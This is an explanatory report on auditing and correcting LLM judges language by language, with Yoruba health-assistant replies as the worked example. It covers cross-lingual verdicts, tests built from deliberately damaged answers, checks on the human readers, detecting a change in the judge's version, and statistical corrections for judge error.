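Judges from different families are more likely to make different mistakes. In the study by Mehrabi and colleagues, the two Qwen judges responded similarly to the prompting strategies, with a correlation of 0.82 between their average scores. Aya's correlation with each of them was about 0.4, and Gemma's with any of the others was close to zero. These correlations compare average scores rather than errors on individual texts, but they suggest that a second Qwen judge would add little.

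Only one of the 33 papers that Doğruöz and colleagues surveyed combined several judges' verdicts into one. Fu and Liu had three models vote, and the combined verdict was rarely more consistent than the most consistent of the three alone. Their test contained no wrong answers, so it can't show whether voting makes judges better at rejecting them.

### One judge in several languages

A judge can also reach different verdicts on the same pair in different languages. When *Does the Judge Prefer English?* switched the pairs from English to Chinese, DeepSeek changed 11.1% of its verdicts, but its accuracy fell by only 2.7 points. Ignoring ties, about 4% of its verdicts must have changed from wrong to right. Judging in another language can therefore expose a mistake even when the judge is less accurate in that language.

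*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) introduces SEMJ, a method based on this idea. The judge translates an item into four languages and decides in each one whether the answer is correct, giving reasons. If fewer than 80% of the language pairs agree, the verdicts and reasons go back into the prompt and the judge tries again, for up to three rounds. A single dissenting verdict leaves only 50% of the pairs in agreement, so the judge continues until all four verdicts match or it runs out of rounds.

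The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on five tests where half the answers were correct:

| Test | Single verdict | Vote across languages | Reconsidering in one language | SEMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X (ambiguous pronouns) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
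| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

SEMJ improved accuracy and consistency on all five. Having the judge reconsider in only one language produced between a quarter and two thirds of the accuracy gain. Stronger judges also benefited, with GPT-4.1 rising from 82.8% to 85.4% on XCOPA and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6%. However, going beyond three rounds made the Qwen judge more consistent but less accurate, so agreement between languages isn't a reliable signal on its own for when to stop.

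The plain vote did surprisingly badly on XCOPA and Wino-X. Fu and Lu attribute this to noise in the verdicts, but voting normally reduces noise. When single verdicts are right 67% of the time, a vote can drop to 50% only if the mistakes fall on the same items in most languages, or if the vote worked differently from the single verdicts.

Fu and Lu also counted how often at least one language gave the right verdict, and took the high figure as evidence that languages contain complementary knowledge. This is weak evidence, because four random guesses at a yes-or-no question would include the right answer 94% of the time. The improvement in SEMJ's final verdicts is more convincing.

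SEMJ may help least with languages the judge understands poorly, which is where a team most needs help. If the judge misreads a Yoruba answer before translating it, all four versions will contain the same misreading. Its verdicts may then agree immediately, so it never reconsiders. This is an inference from how the method works. SEMJ also takes a lot of computation, since a difficult item can need a dozen or more verdicts as well as the translations.

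### Languages with almost no data

SEMJ's XCOPA test included Quechua and Haitian Creole. Accuracy improved in every language, and more in low- and mid-resource languages than in high-resource ones. But the judge's average accuracy without SEMJ was only 58.6%, and even with SEMJ it made many mistakes. Mehrabi and colleagues' human-scored translations included Ewe and Luganda, but the pooled correlations don't show how well any strategy worked in either language.

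There is less evidence for trained judges. Anugraha and colleagues asked 20 native speakers of 12 languages to rate the reasoning of mR3, a trained judge, in their own language. Some of these languages were absent from mR3's training data. On a scale from 1 to 3, mR3 averaged 2.78 for factual accuracy, and the model it was trained from averaged 2.06. The improvement is encouraging, but the ratings don't show whether mR3's verdicts were more accurate in those languages.

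These languages all have test sets or speakers whom researchers could recruit. None of the studies shows that any of the four approaches makes a judge reliable in a language with almost no text. Translation and SEMJ need a model that can already translate the language, and a panel needs some members that can read it.

Adapting a model to a language before training it to judge may work better than translating judging examples into that language. Zubiaga and colleagues found that Latxa 8B, which its developers had already adapted to Basque, reached a correlation of 0.76 on the Basque version of RECON after training on English judging examples. An ordinary Llama of the same size reached 0.72 after training on Basque ones. But the comparison involved only two models, and adapting a model to a language takes text that most languages lack.

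## Auditing and correcting a judge language by language

A team still has to find out how well the judge scores Yoruba, whatever prompt, translation or panel it chooses. An audit compares the judge's scores with those of people who read the language, and with the known quality of a set of answers. The team can often correct for errors that follow a pattern, but no correction will help if the judge's scores don't distinguish good Yoruba from bad.

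*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an audit that Google recommended in October 2026, in which teams have the judge score the same output several times, measure its chance-corrected agreement with human experts, and compare it with other judges. A judge can give consistent scores and agree with other judges without understanding a language such as Yoruba, so the comparison with human experts matters most, and teams have to make it in the language being judged. Cost often limits this comparison. In *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* (2026), native speakers checked the judge in only eight of 23 languages because of the cost.

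### Deciding what the scores are for

The use of the scores determines which errors matter:

| Use | Most damaging error | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two Yoruba assistants, or labelling training pairs | Failing to see which answer is better, or favouring a style | Pairwise accuracy in Yoruba |
| Blocking unsafe answers | Letting unsafe answers through | Error rates at the threshold in use |
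| Comparing Yoruba with English | A language offset or a compressed scale | Scores on parallel and human-scored answers |
| Following quality over several months | A change in the judge | Scores on a fixed set of answers |

The team should also settle the judge's version, prompt and scale before the audit. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected human and LLM ratings on three scales and found the closest agreement on 0–5, so the results of an audit on one scale may not hold for another. If the team rewords the prompt after looking at the judge's mistakes, it needs new answers for the final audit. Otherwise it will be testing the judge on the same answers it used to improve the prompt.

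### Choosing and checking the readers

The health assistant needs people who read Yoruba well and people who can tell whether medical advice is right. These may be different people, scoring different criteria. The team should record each person's first language, regional variety, other languages, schooling, and experience with written Yoruba and its tone marks. It can then check whether readers from one background score differently from the rest, as some of Winke and colleagues' raters did.

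*Whose Gold?* (2026) recommends reporting who the annotators were along with any agreement figure, because a different pool of annotators can change the figure. It also recommends keeping each person's labels. Two of the four collections it examined had discarded the annotators' identities, which made this kind of analysis impossible. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* offers a correction for cases where the readers differ from the assistant's users, for example because the readers all live in cities. The correction relies partly on an LLM that imitates raters with particular backgrounds, so in Yoruba it might bring back the problem the audit is meant to detect.

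Readers should score the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the verdict, and the paper warns that this makes people more likely to agree with it. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* also criticises the common practice of having a person review and correct the judge's scores.

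Some answers need scores from several people, but not everyone has to score every answer. *AltRA-Test* (November 2026) presents a test of LLM judges for cases where each annotator labels only a few items. In simulations, the results barely changed whether each annotator labelled one item or all of them, and a panel of three made the most efficient use of labels. Tasks with few labels per item, or with only two possible labels, needed more items. The test can't detect a bias that the judge shares with the annotators, such as undervaluing a regional variety of Yoruba.

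Studies often have few items that more than one person has judged. *ReFigBench* (2026) had 4,270 usable human judgements of reconstructed scientific figures, but only 154 of the pairs were judged by more than one person. Split evenly across ten languages, that would be about 15 pairs each, too few to tell whether Yoruba readers agree with each other less than English readers do.

The best number of readers per answer depends on the question. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google study of how to divide a budget between more items and more raters. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the study found that three to five raters per item are often too few and that at least ten are needed. About 1,000 labels can be enough if the team divides them well between items and raters. Finding the majority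 verdict takes many items with fewer raters each, while measuring the range of opinion takes more raters per item. For the health assistant, this suggests having two or three experts judge whether a dose is correct and more readers judge whether a reply sounds polite.

The team should check the readers too. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two texts were. It gave some pairs to several people, showed some to the same person twice, and included pairs of identical texts. People gave the identical pairs the top score 46 times out of 48. A Yoruba audit could show readers some answers again a week later and include a few obviously scrambled ones.

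### Parallel answers, local answers and repeats

Auditors can detect a language offset by having the judge score parallel answers in two languages. One person translates an English answer into Yoruba, and another checks that the translation is as good an answer as the original. The set should include poor and middling answers as well as excellent ones, because a judge can be too generous to bad answers and too harsh on good ones. The checkers must also make sure that the translator hasn't improved the bad answers.

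Consistent scores on parallel answers don't prove that a judge is working. In the test by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave each of 300 advice answers the same safety label in all six languages. It seems to have used only one label throughout, which would make its labels match whether or not the answers were safe.

Locally written answers test what translation leaves out, such as the choice between *o* and *ẹ*, the names of local remedies, and idioms. Yoruba speakers should write the questions, and the assistant should write some of the answers, since the judge will have to score answers like these. There is no English version to compare them with, so the judge's scores mean little unless readers score the answers too.

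The judge should also score some answers twice. Large changes show that it is inconsistent, but stable scores are only weak evidence that it is accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges in commercial use whose repeated scores had a reliability above 0.95, although they clearly favoured answers in one position. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two judges running on local computers with nine people, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. According to the summary in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), the judges' scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to the human scores. Because the people agreed so closely, disagreement among them can't explain the weak relationship.

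Repeated judgments are more useful for finding answers that a person should check. *CompOrca* (2026) had a judge decide five times whether each answer complied with its instruction. When one or two of the five verdicts were "non-compliant", the majority verdict agreed with people less than half the time. Discarding every answer with mixed verdicts raised the judge's agreement with people from 83% to 92% in the checked sample, but only because this removed the difficult answers.

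### Answers damaged in known ways

*BabelJudge*, a June 2026 test, needs no human scores. It damages a copy of a good answer and asks the judge which version is better. A program deletes the final sentences, shuffles sentences, changes numbers, removes names or repeats sentences. Repetition makes the worse answer longer, so it tests whether the judge favours length.

The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a formula combines the results:

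reliability = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × order consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × size of position bias) × length penalty

Position bias is the difference in accuracy between the two orders. The length penalty lowers the score only if the judge prefers padded answers more than half the time, which didn't happen here. The judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Language | Accuracy | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the padded answer | Reliability |
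|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 17.5% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 17.5% | 0.550 |

The gap between Hindi and Swahili is 0.164. The paper calls this 23 points, but it is 23% of the Hindi score.

The paper also compares the Swahili verdicts to coin flips, which is too harsh. If there were no ties, its figures imply that the judge chose the original in both orders for 40% of Swahili pairs, chose the damaged copy in both for 8%, and changed its verdict for the other 52%. A coin would give 25%, 25% and 50%. When the judge's Swahili verdict was the same in both orders, it was right about five times out of six. A team could keep those verdicts and send the rest, more than half the pairs, to readers.

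These results are only a demonstration, with one small judge, four languages and ten original answers per language. The Hindi figure for padded answers comes from 10 verdicts out of 40, and the English one from 3 out of 40. The program may also have damaged the answers unevenly. It finds names partly by their capital letters, which Hindi and Arabic don't have, and it can't change a number in an answer that contains none. If it left a copy unchanged, neither answer in that pair was better.

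A team can use the same method, damaging answers in ways that match the errors it fears. For the health assistant, it could change a dose, delete a "not", replace *ẹ* with *o* when the user is an elder, or alter a tone mark so that one word becomes another. A Yoruba reader should confirm that each change makes the answer worse. For grammar, *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) mentions MultiBLiMP, a collection of correct and incorrect sentence pairs in 101 languages that its developers built automatically, without human validation. According to the paper's title, having an LLM check such pairs makes the test easier for LLMs, so people should check them instead.

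Deliberately damaged answers are usually easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, so a judge that fails on them is unfit. Any judge that passes still has to be tested on real answers.

### Telling the faults apart

With these texts, the team can test for each fault separately:

| Fault | Calculation | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Language offset | Average of (judge − human) in Yoruba, minus the same average in English | A result far from zero |
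| Compressed scale | Judge's gap between good and bad answers ÷ people's gap | A much lower ratio in Yoruba than in English |
| Inconsistency | Share of verdicts that stay the same when the order changes or the judge repeats the task | A lower share in Yoruba |
| Text preference | Accuracy when the correct answer has the feature, minus accuracy when the wrong one has it | A result far from zero |

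If the judge scores Yoruba answers 0.4 points higher than human readers do and English answers 0.1 points lower, the offset between the two languages is 0.5 points. This assumes that a human score of 3 means the same in both languages, which the team can check by having bilingual readers score some answers in each.

For the compressed scale, the auditor should use one reader's scores to sort the answers into good and bad, and a different reader's scores to measure the human gap between the two groups. Sunkavalli took the same precaution with the English essays.

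To test whether the judge prefers translated-sounding text, the team can write a natural and a translated-sounding version of each answer, put the same medical error into one of them, and compare the judge's accuracy, as *Fairness or Fluency?* did for English.

Inconsistency also depends on the judge's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. When Sunkavalli set the temperature to zero, 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats disappeared, depending on the judge, but the average scores moved by no more than 9 points out of 1000. A team can therefore make a judge look much more consistent without making it more accurate.

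### How many human-scored answers are enough

Suppose the differences between a judge's scores and human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point on a 1–5 scale. Thirty scored answers in each language would be enough to estimate the offset between two languages to within about 0.5 points, and 100 in each to within about 0.3.

In the audit of twelve judges, Sunkavalli tested how many human-scored essays are needed to correct a judge. He calculated each judge's average departure from the human scores on an anchor set, subtracted it from the judge's other scores, and measured the typical error that remained on 400 different essays:

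| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error, in points out of 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 100 | 178 |

Thirty anchors gave more than 90% of the improvement that 100 gave. Fitting a line can stretch a compressed scale as well as shift it, but its advantage over simple subtraction was too small to be sure it was real. Matching the whole distribution did worse because it has more to estimate and fitted noise in the sample. These results are averages over twelve judges scoring Portuguese, a language they all command well. In Yoruba, where a judge's errors may vary more from answer to answer, 30 anchors could be too few.

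Some teams will have fewer human scores. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (2025) presents a way to check a judge against very few of them, after a case with only 25 scored samples per model. *Metric Match* (2026) selects answers for people to score so that the sample resembles the full set, and it estimates a judge's reliability better than random selection does. But the prediction-powered correction described below depends on a random sample, so a team that plans to use it should select the answers at random.

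Checking whether a judge catches rare, serious errors takes a much larger test set. If a judge catches all 30 wrong doses in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. It would have to catch all of about 300 wrong doses to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1%.

### Noticing when the judge changes

If a provider replaces the model behind a judge, the audit no longer describes the judge in use. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores of the same essays. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points out of 1000, and moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. A school that changed versions between two terms could mistake either shift for a change in its students' writing.

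His remedy was to score the same essays with both versions and test whether the average difference was zero. With 20 essays, this test would detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a drop of 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, required about 100 essays. The test needs no new human scores, but the team must save the old version's scores before the provider withdraws it.

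For another scale, the number of answers needed to catch a shift 80% of the time is roughly:

(2.8 × standard deviation of the changes ÷ smallest shift that matters)²

If individual scores typically change by 0.5 points between versions of the judge and the team wants to detect an average shift of 0.3, it needs about 22 answers in Yoruba and another 22 in English. An update might change the judge's scores in one language and not the other. The need to check both languages is an inference, since the monitor used only Portuguese essays.

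Once the monitor detects a shift, the team has to recalibrate the new version. In the Sonnet case, using 100 human-scored essays per version reduced the false 133-point decline to nearly zero on average, and 95% of simulated corrections landed within 13 points.

### Correcting the human scores

The readers' scores need correcting before the judge's, because readers also differ in severity. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled the same 168 images, and their average labels ranged from 0.82 to 1.26.

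Suppose one Yoruba reader typically scores the same answers 0.6 points lower than another. The team could add 0.3 to the strict reader's scores and subtract 0.3 from the lenient reader's. With more readers, it can use a Rasch model to adjust for strictness. Sunkavalli cites a 2026 paper by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish that uses this model to correct human labels in AI evaluation.

Neither method removes a bias that all the readers share, and a judge calibrated on their scores will acquire it.

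### From flagged answers to unsafe answers

Suppose the judge flags 10% of the assistant's Yoruba replies as unsafe. The true share depends on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it leaves alone. The flagged replies are a mixture:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

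Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to LLM judges.

If a judge with a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 10% of replies, 5.9% of replies are unsafe (0.05 ÷ 0.85). If its sensitivity is only 0.60, the true rate is 9.1% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). A judge that misses more unsafe replies in Yoruba than in English could therefore flag 10% in both languages even though the assistant gives unsafe advice about 1.5 times as often in Yoruba.

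These rates need uncertainty intervals, because the team estimates sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels. The standard error is approximately:

√(A + B + C) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

- A = observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ number of replies judged
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of safe replies labelled
- C = true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of unsafe replies labelled

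Suppose that in each language the judge checks 2,000 replies, and people have labelled 150 safe and 50 unsafe ones. The 95% intervals are about 1.7–10.1% for English and 2.5–15.7% for Yoruba. They overlap so much that the team can't say which language has more unsafe replies. About three quarters of the Yoruba uncertainty comes from B, so labelling more safe replies would help most.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 0.1 wide. But the corrected rate in that example is zero, so they cut off the lower half of the interval, which falls below zero. By the formula above, the same judge would need nearly 900 labels if it marked half the answers correct instead of 30%.

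Unsafe replies are also hard to find. If 9% are unsafe, it takes about 550 random labels to find 50. A team may therefore have people check a larger share of the flagged replies, but it must then weight the results. Suppose the judge flags 10% of all replies, and readers check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones and find 55 and 4 unsafe. Unsafe flagged replies then make up 5.5% of the total and unsafe unflagged ones 3.6%, so sensitivity is 5.5 ÷ 9.1, or 60%. Without weighting, it would appear to be 55 ÷ 59, or 93%.

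*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* also sampled its images by the judge's score and reports that leaving out the weights would have distorted one group's estimated bias by more than 0.38.

### When the formula misleads

The formula fails when there are too few labels or the judge is too weak. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* based one estimate of specificity on three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and no formula can recover defects when the judge reports none. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), by contrast, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97, based on 164 labelled pairs, and resampling the data gave usable intervals.

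A team needs to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately in each language. Suppose the judge flags 12% of English replies and 10% of Yoruba replies as unsafe. If the team corrects both figures using the judge's English sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.95), it will conclude that 8.2% of the English replies and 5.9% of the Yoruba replies are unsafe. If the judge's true sensitivity in Yoruba is 0.60 and its specificity is the same, the corrected Yoruba rate is 9.1%, which is higher than the English rate.

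Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this between two models in the same language. He scores a judge by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when marking answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when marking those from Gemma 3 12B. Using one model's error rates for both could make the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. So the team should recheck the judge when it changes the assistant, even if the language is still Yoruba.

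The formula's main advantage is that it works even when the share of good answers in the labelled set differs from the share in the real one. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared it with a method that converts a judge's numerical scores directly into expected human scores. That method gave intervals one ninth as wide, but when the labelled set had an unrepresentative share of good answers, its estimates were off by 0.14, while the formula's stayed within 0.007. If a team builds its labelled set from damaged answers, the formula also requires that the judge find them as hard to recognise as real mistakes. If they are easier, sensitivity will look too high and the corrected rate of unsafe replies will be too low.

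### Prediction-powered inference

For average scores, a team can use prediction-powered inference. The judge scores every answer, people score a random sample, and the sample shows how far the judge is off:

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (human − judge) on the sample

Scores from a small human-rated sample can be used to correct the judge's average. If the judge averages 3.6 on 1,000 Yoruba answers, but averages 3.5 on 50 of them that people rate 3.1 on average, it scores those 50 too high by 0.4. The corrected average for all 1,000 is then 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2. A newer version of this method gives the judge's scores less weight when they correlate poorly with the human scores.

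The judge's contribution depends on its correlation with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses this formula:

effective number of human labels = labels ÷ (1 − correlation² × (1 − labels ÷ answers))

With 50 human labels and 1,000 answers, a squared correlation of 0.6 between the judge's scores and the human labels makes those 50 labels as informative as about 116. At 0.4 the figure is about 81, and at 0.2 it is about 62. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and advises against using the judge below 0.2. He also suggests at least 30 human labels for each condition being compared, and never fewer than 15.

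By that standard, many of the judges in earlier sections offer little. The twelve essay judges' correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 square to 0.22 to 0.31. For the human-scored African translations, Gemma's correlation when given translated instructions (0.455) squares to 0.21, and the other listed correlations square to less than 0.2.

The correction is needed even when agreement is good. In Arawjo's simulations, treating a judge's scores as human ones produced false findings most often when agreement on a rating scale was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a precise judge makes even a small bias look statistically significant. With yes-or-no verdicts, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a false finding about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

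The correction is only as reliable as the expert-labelled sample it is based on. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) compared two sets of answers to 179 questions. The judge put the difference in coverage at 10.0 points, and the corrected estimate was 15.5, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0. The interval was so wide because experts had labelled only two of the 88 questions on which the judge found no difference.

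### What correction can't repair

A judge's average score can be right after correction even though many of its individual scores are wrong. In the audit by Sunkavalli, 16.7% of the variation in scores came from differences in the judges' severity, which subtraction can remove. Another 14.3% came from judges disagreeing about particular essays, which subtraction can't remove. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite originally wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction with 100 anchors, 26% of its decisions were still wrong, with 10% of essays wrongly failed and 16% wrongly passed.

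Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. A shift that small would be acceptable in a monthly report on the health assistant, but an accurate total wouldn't help someone who received an unsafe reply that the judge missed.

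Correction also assumes that there is a right score. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines answers that could reasonably receive more than one rating. If Yoruba readers split into groups with different standards, the team should report the judge's agreement with each group, as *Jury Duty* recommends, instead of correcting the judge towards the groups' average.

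Corrections for each language also break down on text that mixes languages. If such replies are common, they need their own human-scored set.

All of these corrections need evidence from people. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used two LLMs from different families as its reference raters, and acknowledges that the two could agree and still share errors of any size.

### When to stop using a judge

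The team should decide what counts as failure before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to excuse a judge already built into its system. The Redpine evaluation set minimum levels of agreement between its experts in advance, at 0.80 and 0.667. The experts reached only 0.53 and 0.49, so the evaluation drew no conclusion about whether its judges were adequate, even though both judges agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with one another. If Yoruba readers disagree that much, the team should clarify the rubric or train the readers before it rejects or approves the judge.

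A judge should at least beat guessing, and *JudgeArena* (2026) checks this in every language with more than 100 instructions before reporting any results. Guessing gets 60 or more of 100 pairs right about 3% of the time, so a score below 60 on plainly damaged Yoruba answers is a reason to stop using the judge in Yoruba. The judge also shouldn't be used to estimate Yoruba averages if its squared correlation with human readers is below 0.2, because the human labels alone would then be about as informative.

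When a judge is used to block unsafe advice, the acceptable miss rate should depend on the harm that advice could do. If the team can accept missing one unsafe reply in ten, it should check that the lower end of the interval for sensitivity, not just the estimate, is at least 90%. A judge that catches 45 of 50 unsafe replies has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could be below 80%. If the team detects a version change, it should suspend the judge until it has been recalibrated. If the team can't find anyone qualified to read the answers, it has no basis for letting the judge decide what Yoruba speakers see.

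Mehrabi and colleagues write that their results are a reason to validate the judge and prompt in each low-resource language, not to exclude those languages. The team could drop the judge for Yoruba, keep it for English, and pay readers to score a random sample of Yoruba answers. If scores on a 1–5 scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, scoring 50 answers a month would give the average to within about 0.3 points. Readers would also need to check the riskiest replies before users saw them, since a monthly sample can't be relied on to catch a single dangerous dose.
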